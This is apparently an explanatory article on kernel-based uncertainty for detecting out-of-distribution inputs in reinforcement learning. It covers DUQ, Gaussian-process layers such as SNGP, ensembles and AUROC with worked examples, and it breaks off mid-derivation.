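# Kernel-based uncertainty for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in reinforcement learning

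## Unfamiliar inputs, latent features and kernels

Kernel-based uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for judging how far to trust a neural network's output on a given input. The methods compare the input with the training data, using the list of numbers that the network computes from each input on the way to its output. A function called a kernel converts the distance between two such lists into a similarity between 0 and 1. If an input has low similarity to everything in the training data, the network probably wasn't trained on anything like it. The first main tests were on image classifiers. Researchers now also use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and in training chatbots on human judgements.

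### Agents and reward models

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent uses a policy to map its state, a description of its present situation, to an action. The environment returns a new observation, which the agent uses to update its state. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A standard practice task is the cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep the pole hinged to it upright. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up.

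Many agents choose their actions by way of a Q-value, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that the best possible Q-values satisfy, known as the Bellman equation:

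Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is an average over possible next states. A deep Q-network estimates Q from a state and an action, and is trained to reduce the gap between the two sides of the equation. The right-hand side contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in the estimate for an unfamiliar state can cause errors in the estimates for familiar ones.

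For some tasks nobody can write the reward function down. What makes an answer from a chatbot good is an example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this in three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the usual assumption about such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

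P(preferred over rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. In control tasks, people compare short stretches of behaviour called trajectory segments, so the reward model takes these as input instead, and *RENEW* (2026) applies the same formula to them. An unfamiliar input may therefore be a state, a state paired with an action, a trajectory segment or a piece of text, depending on which network is being checked.

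### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training inputs, by a standard of likeness that must be stated for the definition to mean anything. For example, a cartoon of a cat and a photograph of an aeroplane both differ from the training data of a classifier that has learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but only the cartoon has a correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of calling a change that preserves the labels a covariate shift and one that introduces new classes a semantic shift. Whether the classifier should flag the cartoon depends on what it is for.

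*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that low probability density under the training distribution does not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs, even when the density is known exactly. This is because density depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible map f lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it squeezes space. In one dimension, the new density at f(x) is p(x) / |f′(x)|. For example, a three-dimensional bell curve centred on the origin has its highest density there in x, y, z coordinates. Describing the same points by their distance r from the origin and two angles introduces a factor of r², which makes the density zero at the origin. A rule that flags low-density points would then flag the origin, although the points themselves have not moved.

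Le Lan and Dinh's argument allows any continuous invertible map, including ones nobody would pick, so density scores may still work well in practice. But which inputs count as unusual depends on the choice of coordinates. With a kernel method, choosing the coordinates means choosing which network layer to use for computing distances.

### Faulty sensors and changed physics

States and observations in reinforcement learning have no class labels, so the distinction between covariate and semantic shift has to be adapted. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) proposes distinguishing semantic from sensory anomalies. A semantic anomaly changes the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the next state given the current state and action, whereas a sensory anomaly changes only the agent's observations.

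In the cart-pole task, for example, if a faulty sensor adds noise to the pole's angle, the pole moves as before but the agent reads the wrong angle. If gravity changes, the readings are correct but the pole falls at a rate the agent has never seen. Nasvytis and colleagues produced both anomalies with the same noise. Adding it to the state after each transition corrupts only the agent's reading, while adding it before the transition changes what happens next.

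A method that scores one state at a time may be slow to detect a change in dynamics. Under heavier gravity, for example, the cart-pole may at first pass only through angles and speeds that were common in training. Only the transitions between states are new, so the method cannot detect the change until the policy starts to fail and the pole reaches an unusual angle.

Real cases can mix the two. In an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, a hailstorm both clutters a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road slippery. An agent can also reach unfamiliar states while its sensors and the rules of movement stay the same. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half. They then swapped the start and target, so the agent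 faced states that had never come up in training.

### Lack of data and plain randomness

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or the measurements and can't be reduced this way. An agent that has pulled a slot machine's lever ten thousand times has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the average payout but still has plenty of aleatoric uncertainty about the next pull. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that regions with high epistemic uncertainty are promising to explore, while those with high aleatoric uncertainty may be uninformative or dangerous.

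Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its inputs. For example, gusts of wind are pure randomness to a cart-pole agent unless it has a wind gauge, which would let it learn about them.

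Epistemic uncertainty seems a natural way to flag OOD inputs, and Sedlmeier and colleagues build on an older finding that it is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Li and colleagues object that an input can be OOD without having high epistemic uncertainty. If a classifier were trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, its parameters would settle and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even for aeroplanes, which would still be OOD. They saw this effect in a small experiment with a Bayesian output layer, whose OOD detection got worse as its training set grew. Their objection concerns uncertainty about a network's parameters. It applies less to distance from the training data, since adding more pictures of cats and dogs need not bring aeroplanes any closer to that data.

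### Confident answers far from the data

Most classifiers already output something that looks like a confidence. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these probabilities can be badly misleading. In networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, the probability of some class tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

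This happens because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters its last region. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, the gaps between logits widen, and softmax exponentiates those gaps. With two classes and a gap of 1, the confidence is 73%. Ten times further out, the gap is roughly 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%, even with no training data nearby. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region.

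The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded and so they cannot lie arbitrarily far from the data. Some physical quantities in a control task, such as speeds, have no built-in limit. Charpentier and colleagues point to the same overconfidence at extreme states in standard policy networks. Possible fixes include using kernels and changing the output layer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the output layer by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate far from the data.

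### Kernels on latent features

Latent features are the vector z that a network computes from an input before its output layer, and the space of such vectors is the latent space. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares two of them:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the two vectors coincide, 0.61 when they are σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The kernel scale σ therefore determines how close two vectors must be to count as near.

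Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier built from such kernels, unlike a ReLU network, becomes uncertain far from the training data. Its logits are weighted sums of kernels, one for each training point. Far from all the data, every kernel is close to 0, so the logits are too, and softmax gives the classes almost equal probabilities. For example, with two classes whose weights differ by 10 in total, their bound guarantees a confidence between 45% and 55% once the nearest training point is about three kernel scales away. They worked with distances between raw inputs. In latent space, the guarantee covers only inputs whose features are far from the training features, and an unfamiliar input's features may not be.

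Kernel density estimation uses the same function to estimate a probability density. It places one kernel on each of n data points, averages them, and divides by the constant that makes the total area 1. In one dimension:

p(x) = [k(x, x₁) + … + k(x, xₙ)] / (n · σ√(2π))

The table below gives scores for four positions on a line with data points at 1, 2 and 6, using σ = 1. Its last column comes from a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at one point from measured values nearby. The model also gives a posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains after the measurements. Here the measurements are exact, and the variance before any measurement is 1.

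| Position | Largest kernel value | Sum of kernel values | Estimated density | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.77 | 0.235 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.133 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.037 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

Position 10 is the most unfamiliar by every measure in the table, but the order of the top two rows depends on the measure. Position 6 lies exactly on a data point, so it has the largest possible kernel value and no remaining variance. Position 1.5 has two close neighbours and nearly twice the density of position 6.

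Only the density column holds a probability density, though people loosely call all of these scores density-style. The sum of kernel values is a soft count of similar experiences, and it rises with every repeat visit. The largest kernel value ignores repeats, so a state that the agent has visited once scores the same as one it has visited a thousand times. The posterior variance measures what is still unknown about a function. In one example of the loose usage, a comparison table by Gillis and Trappenberg labels three methods "feature-density", although DUQ measures kernel distance to class centroids (one reference point per class), DDU fits a true density and DUE uses a deep-kernel model related to Gaussian processes. A threshold or a guarantee for one of these quantities does not carry over to another.

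None of them can use information that the latent features leave out. A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes from each other, so its features may not separate those classes from unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

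### AUROC and ensembles

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so the detector barely distinguished the dogs from the training classes. Suppose three familiar inputs have unusualness scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, at each alarm threshold.

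AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore also count the steps before a detector raises one. Their AUROC figures can be misleading because they report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A detector that ranked OOD inputs as more familiar than training inputs, with an AUROC of 0.3, would be reported as 0.7.

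The main rival to kernel scores is the ensemble: several networks that learn the same task separately from different random starting weights. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If each of M networks outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² (here the network's own noise estimate, not the kernel scale), the total splits in two:

total variance = average of the σₘ² (aleatoric) + variance of the μₘ (epistemic)

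Suppose five Q-networks value an action at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The epistemic part of the uncertainty, measured as the variance of these estimates, is 0.4. At another state the networks give 2, 7, 11, 12 and 18, which have the same mean of 10 but a variance of 28.4.

Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, though they add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, M, and five is a common choice. Sedlmeier and colleagues reduced the computation by using ten output heads that share the same hidden layers, with each head trained on a random subset of about a fifth of the data. A kernel score needs only one network and one pass through it. An ensemble also has no built-in measure of distance from the training data. Its members disagree on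 an unfamiliar input only if they extrapolate differently, which Charpentier and colleagues point out is not guaranteed with a finite number of members.

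## How an RBF network scores familiarity

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) is a classification method that also scores how familiar each input is. It replaces the softmax output with RBF kernels. The network stores one centroid for each class, and an input's familiarity score is the largest kernel value between its features and any centroid. The method is called deterministic because one network computes the score in one pass, without random sampling. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020).

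### From features to a score

DUQ starts with a feature extractor, an ordinary deep network without its last layer, which turns an input x into latent features f(x). Each class c has its own matrix W_c, which converts the features into a vector of n numbers. The kernel compares this vector with the centroid e_c, which also has n numbers:

K_c = exp(−D_c / 2σ²), where D_c = (1/n) · ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖²

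D_c is the squared distance to the centroid, averaged over the n coordinates. Averaging keeps D_c at about the same size whether n is 10 or 500, so σ does not have to grow with n. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and that K_c is the familiarity score.

The matrices let each class use different features. The matrix for cats, for example, can give weight to ear shape and none to background colour, so that cats on any background land near the cat centroid. But an input that is unusual only in features given no weight will land there too.

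Suppose a network for cats and dogs uses σ = 0.1, so 2σ² = 0.02, and flags any input with a familiarity score below 0.5. The last column of the table gives the cat's share of the two kernel values, which is the confidence a classifier would report if it scaled them to add up to 1.

| Input | D to cat | D to dog | K for cat | K for dog | Result | Cat's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.02 | accepted as a cat | 98% |
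| B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | flagged | 82% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁸ | flagged | 99.99997% |

The cat's share is highest for input C, even though C is far from both centroids. Dividing by the sum hides how small both kernel values are, and the result resembles the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for softmax networks. DUQ doesn't divide by the sum, so all its kernel values can be low at once. The threshold of 0.5 is only an illustration. In practice, it could be set using familiar inputs held out from training, for instance at the value that flags 5% of them.

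### Getting an RBF network to train

Researchers in the 1990s found RBF networks hard to train. The DUQ paper describes a new loss function and a new way of updating the centroids, which together made these networks as accurate as softmax classifiers.

Part of the difficulty is that the kernel is nearly flat far from its centre. Early in training, an input's features may be far from the right centroid, as with input C. If the loss is the squared error (1 − K)², the gradient that moves the features towards the centroid is proportional to K(1 − K). For input C this is about 10⁻¹¹, so training on it has almost no effect.

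Training the centroids by gradient descent along with the rest of the network also causes problems, because each step moves both the features and the centroids they are supposed to approach. If the loss only pulls features towards their own centroid, the network can minimise it perfectly but uselessly by mapping every input to one point and putting all the centroids there.

DUQ's loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which is why its name is one-versus-rest cross-entropy:

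L = −Σ_c [ y_c · log K_c + (1 − y_c) · log(1 − K_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Since K_c is an exponential, −log K_c is D_c / 2σ². The loss for the correct class therefore grows in proportion to the squared distance, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the distance grows. If inputs A, B and C all show cats, this loss is 0.25 for A, 2.5 for B and 25 for C.

The other term pushes features away from the wrong centroids. It is 0.69 when K_c is 0.5 but only 0.02 when K_c is 0.02, so it mostly affects features that are too close to a wrong centroid. It becomes infinite if all the features and centroids sit at one point, which rules out that useless solution.

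The centroids follow a moving average instead of gradient descent. For each class, the training procedure keeps a running count N_c and a running sum m_c, and updates them after each batch of examples:

N_c ← λ · N_c + (1 − λ) · (number of class-c examples in the batch)

m_c ← λ · m_c + (1 − λ) · (sum of W_c f(x) over those examples)

e_c = m_c / N_c

With λ = 0.999, a typical batch moves the centroid 0.1% of the way towards the batch's average. If one coordinate of the centroid is 1 and the batch average is 3, the new value is 1.002. If a batch has no examples of the class, N_c and m_c shrink by the same factor, so the centroid doesn't move. The features therefore have an almost fixed target from one batch to the next.

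Training can still fail. DUQ also uses a gradient penalty, an extra loss term meant to keep the features sensitive to changes in the input. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that this penalty can destabilize the training of deep networks. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) could not get DUQ to converge to a reasonable model on two larger image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They replaced the penalty with a different constraint and started with a feature extractor they had already trained. Training the whole network together worked only after they carefully balanced the kernel scale, λ and the learning rate.

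### Test results and costs

The two-moons dataset, a common first test for uncertainty methods, consists of two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. In the DUQ paper, DUQ is confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. An ensemble is uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and stays confident far from the data, because its members extrapolate in much the same way. This example shows what the method is for, but points on a plane are a much easier case than images.

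The paper also trained DUQ on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and tested whether it could tell new pictures of clothes from the handwritten digits of MNIST. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.861 for an ensemble of five networks. This means that DUQ ranked a digit as more familiar than a piece of clothing in 4.5% of pairs, and the ensemble did so in about 14%. A likelihood-ratio method scored higher than both, at 0.994, but it needs two extra generative models, which play no part in classifying clothes, and compares the probabilities they assign to an image. DUQ's result was strong for a single classifier in 2020, though clothes and digits are not hard to tell apart.

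DUQ saves less computation in training than in scoring. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) measured DUQ's running time at 3.5 times that of a softmax network, compared with 5 times for an ensemble of five. The ensemble was also the better detector in their test on photographs, scoring 0.967 to DUQ's 0.940.

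The class matrices also take up memory. With ten classes, 512 features and centroids of 512 numbers, they contain about 2.6 million weights, compared with about 5,000 for a softmax layer. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a network with 2,048 features, centroids of 512 numbers would require about a billion weights, roughly forty times as many as the rest of a standard ResNet-50 network. Shorter centroids reduce the number of weights proportionally.

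DUQ has done less well in later comparisons. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods on shared tasks, training each three times. The table combines their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with those of Kotelevskii and colleagues. Its last column shows results for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class. The ensembles have five members in the first three rows and ten in the last two.

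| Source | Training data | OOD data | DUQ | Ensemble | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | photographs of house numbers | 0.887 | 0.829 | 0.896 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | ImageNet | artistic versions of the training classes | 0.733 | 0.844 | 0.742 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues | ImageNet | objects from other classes | 0.714 | 0.519 | 0.741 |
| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
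| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | four less similar datasets | 0.902 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

On CIFAR-10, DUQ did slightly worse than an ordinary softmax network, which scored 0.872 and 0.912. DUQ's lead over the ensemble in the first row is 0.058, which is less than the standard deviation of its own results across runs (0.063). Gillis and Trappenberg repeat a warning from earlier work that single-network uncertainty estimates are sensitive to architecture and training choices. This sensitivity would help explain why DUQ's performance relative to ensembles varies so much between studies.

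Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which the uncertainty score decides which examples to label next. On a dataset that describes each handwritten capital letter by 17 numbers, DUQ's accuracy averaged 20% over the course of the runs, while a plain network that picked its examples at random averaged 93%. So the DUQ network had failed to learn the task itself. Several other methods failed on the same data, so kernels may not be to blame, but on CIFAR-10 photographs DUQ came close to the ensembles. In control tasks, the input is often a short list of numbers instead of an image, so settings that work for images may not work for an agent's state.

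### Familiarity and density

The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), like Gillis and Trappenberg, groups DUQ with density-based methods, although DUQ's score is not a true density.

DUQ's kernel always peaks at 1, whatever its width, whereas a probability density has to be taller when it is narrower because its total area is 1. Suppose there is only one feature, and W is 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. The dog peak is then half as wide, so a density would be twice as high at the dog centroid as at the cat centroid, but both familiarity scores are 1. If W_c ignores a feature, the kernel is constant in that direction, so the area under it is infinite and no rescaling can turn it into a density.

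The score also doesn't account for how much data each class has. The training procedure keeps the count N_c, but uses it only to compute the average e_c. At a given distance, a centroid built from 10 examples therefore gives the same score as one built from 10,000, even though the training data would be 1,000 times denser around the second if the two classes were equally spread out.

This makes little difference on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of examples. An agent's experience is much less balanced. A trained cart-pole agent may see thousands of nearly upright poles for every steeply leaning one, and DUQ's score would not reflect how little the agent had learned about the steep ones.

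Kotelevskii and colleagues propose a kernel method that does keep the count. They call it Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ), and it works on the features of a network that has already been trained. For two classes, its epistemic uncertainty is proportional to τ, where

τ² = (C / N) · η(1 − η) / p(x)

N is the number of training examples, p(x) is a normalised density estimate, and C is a constant that depends on the kernel. The probability of the first class, η, comes from a vote among nearby training examples, each weighted by its kernel value. If N rises from 10 to 10,000 while p(x) and η stay the same, τ falls by a factor of √1000, or about 32, but DUQ's score does not change.

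Using a true density does not always improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. DDU beat DUQ in every row of the table above, though twice by only 0.009. But the Posterior Network, which multiplies each class's density by the number of training examples in that class, scored below DUQ in both of Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, at 0.837 and 0.887. The type of density estimate also matters. Kotelevskii and colleagues tested two types in NUQ, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. A sum of RBF kernels gave an AUROC of 0.844, and a mixture of bell curves gave 0.897.

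### Low scores on familiar inputs

A low DUQ score does not always mean that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the training set contains a thousand near-identical blurred pictures, half labelled "cat" and half labelled "dog". For both the cat and dog kernels, the average loss on these pictures is −0.5 log K − 0.5 log(1 − K), where K is the kernel's value. This loss is smallest at K = 0.5, so training drives both values towards 0.5 even though the network has seen a thousand such pictures.

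Wherever there is plenty of training data, the loss is smallest when K_c equals the probability of class c. An input that could equally well belong to any of three classes should therefore score 0.33, and the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier example would flag it. A clear picture of something new could get the same score. The ambiguous input has aleatoric uncertainty and the new one has epistemic uncertainty, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) criticizes DUQ for being unable to separate the two. The paper's method, DDU, reports them separately, using the density of the features for epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes) for aleatoric uncertainty.

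An agent that explores by seeking out low scores might keep returning to an ambiguous state without learning anything, because more visits would raise the score of a state that was merely new but not of one that was ambiguous.

### Adapting the score to agents

DUQ uses class labels to decide which centroid an input should approach and which examples count towards each centroid's average. A Q-network has no such labels because it estimates numbers, and van Amersfoort and colleagues write that DUQ's loss "cannot be extended to regression". Their replacement uses a Gaussian process as the output layer, which can predict both classes and numbers.

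One way to keep DUQ's loss would be to treat actions as classes. In the cart-pole task, each state would be labeled "left" or "right" according to the trained agent's action. But when the pole is almost upright, both pushes are about equally good, so the labels are likely to be mixed. By the argument above, the kernel values would settle near 0.5, and the agent's most familiar states would look uncertain.

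Ranges of value could also serve as classes, with one centroid for states worth 0 to 10, another for 10 to 20, and so on. The loss would then push a state worth 9.9 and a state worth 10.1 towards different centroids, although they are almost equally good. A state's class could also change during training, even if the environment stayed the same, because the targets in Q-learning are themselves estimates that keep changing, as *DEUP* (2021) notes.

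A third option uses no labels. The Q-network trains as usual, a clustering algorithm groups the features of the states it has visited, and the centre of each group serves as a centroid. The largest kernel value is still a familiarity score, and this works with any network. However, training no longer includes DUQ's loss, which pulls familiar states towards a centroid, so the quality of the score is limited by the features the network learns for value prediction. The user must also choose the number of groups.

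An agent's training data changes as its policy improves. With λ = 0.999, a centroid that updates with every batch gives less than 1% of its weight to data from more than 5,000 batches ago. The centroid could drift away from states that the agent mastered early on, and the network would then score those states as unfamiliar. Mixing old experience into each batch, as many agents do, would reduce the drift.

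No one appears to have published a test of DUQ itself inside a reinforcement learning agent. Some agents have an RBF output layer, but its centroids are actions, and it is meant to make the highest-value action easy to find.

The experiment in *DEUP* trains a second model to predict the Q-network's error (the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation), using the logarithm of an estimated density as one of its inputs. The agent adds the predicted error to its Q-values as a bonus for exploring. Because the second model learns the size of the error directly, it needs no classes, and the density does not have to be the only measure of uncertainty. On the cart-pole task, averaged over five runs, this agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) fell sooner than that of every other agent in the comparison. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept and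 leaves more complex environments to future work.

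## Gaussian-process layers and distance awareness

A Gaussian process can predict numbers as well as classes, so a Q-network can use one as its output layer without inventing class labels. The Gaussian process's uncertainty also falls as data accumulate, whereas DUQ's score does not depend on the amount of data. The best-known design for such a layer is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and gave a fuller account in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*.

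### What distance awareness means

Distance awareness is the property that a model's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues define it for a model that predicts a distribution p(y | x) over outputs y for each input x. Let d(x, x′) be a suitable distance between two inputs. The model is distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty u, such as the variance or entropy of its prediction, satisfies

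u(x) = v(average of d(x, x′) over the training inputs x′)

where v is a monotonic function, meaning here that it rises with distance. The definition leaves the choice of d to the user. For sentences, d should reflect differences in meaning, not the number of changed letters.

Averaging the distances causes trouble when the training data form separate groups. Suppose half the data lie at 0 on a line and half at 10. The average distance to the data is 5 at position 0, 5 at position 10 and 5 everywhere in between. A model that met the definition exactly would be as uncertain at 0, where it has half its data, as at 5, where it has none. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) restates the definition with squared distances, which makes the problem worse because the average is then 50 at position 0 but only 25 at position 5. Even the Gaussian process, Liu and colleagues'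 standard example of a distance-aware model, does not strictly meet the definition if its kernel scale is small compared with the gap. Its uncertainty does rise to a maximum as an input moves away from all the data, which is a weaker property but the useful one for flagging OOD inputs.

Liu and colleagues argue for distance awareness by treating prediction as a game against nature. The model chooses its probabilities, and nature then chooses the true labels outside the training domain to make the model's loss as large as possible. They prove that the model's best strategy is to use what it has learned inside the domain and to give all classes equal probability outside it. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 0.9 whatever the true class is, while a fully confident wrong answer gives a loss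 of 2.

To follow this strategy, the model must estimate how likely an input is to come from the training domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that it needs a good measure of distance, but this step is an intuition, not part of the proof. Another signal of whether an input belongs to the domain might also work. They acknowledge that assuming the worst case is too pessimistic when a new class resembles an old one, as pickup trucks resemble trucks.

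### Variance after one measurement and after many

A Gaussian process models an unknown function as random. Before any measurements, the function's value at each input x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance k(x, x), where k is the kernel. This variance is 1 in the examples below. The kernel also gives the correlation between the values at two inputs, which is high for nearby inputs, so their values tend to be similar.

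After measurements at a set of inputs X, the posterior variance at x is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + noise · I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the measured inputs, and k(X, x) is the same values as a column. K is the matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, "noise" is the variance of the measurement errors, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before any measurements, and the second is how much the measurements reduce it.

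With one measurement and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula reduces to 1 − k² / 1.01, where k is the kernel value between x and the measured input. The table shows the result for a measured value of 5.

| Distance from the measurement | Kernel value | Predicted value | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.95 | 0.01 |
| 1 kernel scale | 0.61 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 kernel scales | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
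| 3 kernel scales | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.9999 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to 0, which can affect how an agent treats unfamiliar states. In the cart-pole task, every step gives a reward of 1, so a value of 0 makes an unfamiliar state look as bad as possible. If a task instead gives a reward of −1 at every step, 0 is the best possible value, and the agent may head straight for the unfamiliar state.

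Repeated measurements lower the variance because their errors average out. Measuring the same input n times has the same effect as measuring it once with a noise variance n times smaller. The variance at the measured input therefore falls from 0.0099 after one measurement to 0.0010 after ten. Repetition matters more when measurements are noisy. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.50 after one measurement, 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred. DUQ's centroid would stay in the same place however many measurements the agent made, and the input's familiarity score would stay at 1. But one kernel scale away from the input, the Gaussian process's variance never falls below 0.63, even with unlimited repetition.

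The variance formula does not include the measured values. With the kernel and noise level fixed, two states that an agent visits equally often, and that have equally many neighbours, have the same variance, even if one gives steady rewards and the other gives highly variable ones. An agent that explores by seeking high variance would therefore eventually stop seeking out the random state, whereas one that used DUQ's score might keep returning to it. But the variance also does not indicate when a prediction at a familiar input is wrong.

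The main obstacle is computation. Inverting an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so an agent with a million stored states would need about 10¹⁸ operations.

### Gaussian processes on latent features

Deep kernel learning applies the kernel to a network's latent features instead of its raw inputs, and usually trains the network and the Gaussian process together. To reduce computation, it often uses inducing points, a small set of artificial data points that summarise the full dataset and whose positions are adjusted during training. With m inducing points, the number of operations is proportional to n · m² instead of n³, so a hundred of them would reduce the agent's 10¹⁸ operations to about 10¹⁰.

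Training the features this way can make the uncertainty estimate unreliable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that, without constraints on the feature extractor, the training objective pushes inputs far from the data onto the same features as training inputs. Their model, DUE, constrains the extractor to roughly preserve distances between inputs.

Inducing points can also distort the result. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the exact Gaussian process predicted 0 in regions without data, but the inducing-point version predicted negative values that depended on where the points lay. They note that newer versions may fix this. *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that a Gaussian process with inducing points, added to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, failed to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, two sets of photographs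 that are hard to tell apart.

SNGP uses random features instead of inducing points. It passes the latent features h(x) through a layer of D cosine waves:

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The entries of W are drawn from a normal distribution and those of b from the range 0 to 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) approximates the RBF kernel between h(x) and h(x′), with a kernel scale of 1. Each entry of φ is a wave across latent space in a random direction. Two inputs that are close in that space have nearly the same value on every wave, so the products of their entries are mostly positive. For distant inputs, positive and negative products roughly cancel.

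The cancellation is imperfect. With D = 1,024, which Liu and colleagues used, the typical error for distant inputs is 1/√1024, or about 0.03. The true kernel value at three kernel scales is 0.01, so beyond that distance the approximate kernel is mostly noise.

The network's output is now a weighted sum of the D waves, and the only uncertain quantities are the D weights. For two classes, SNGP computes the variance from a D × D matrix A:

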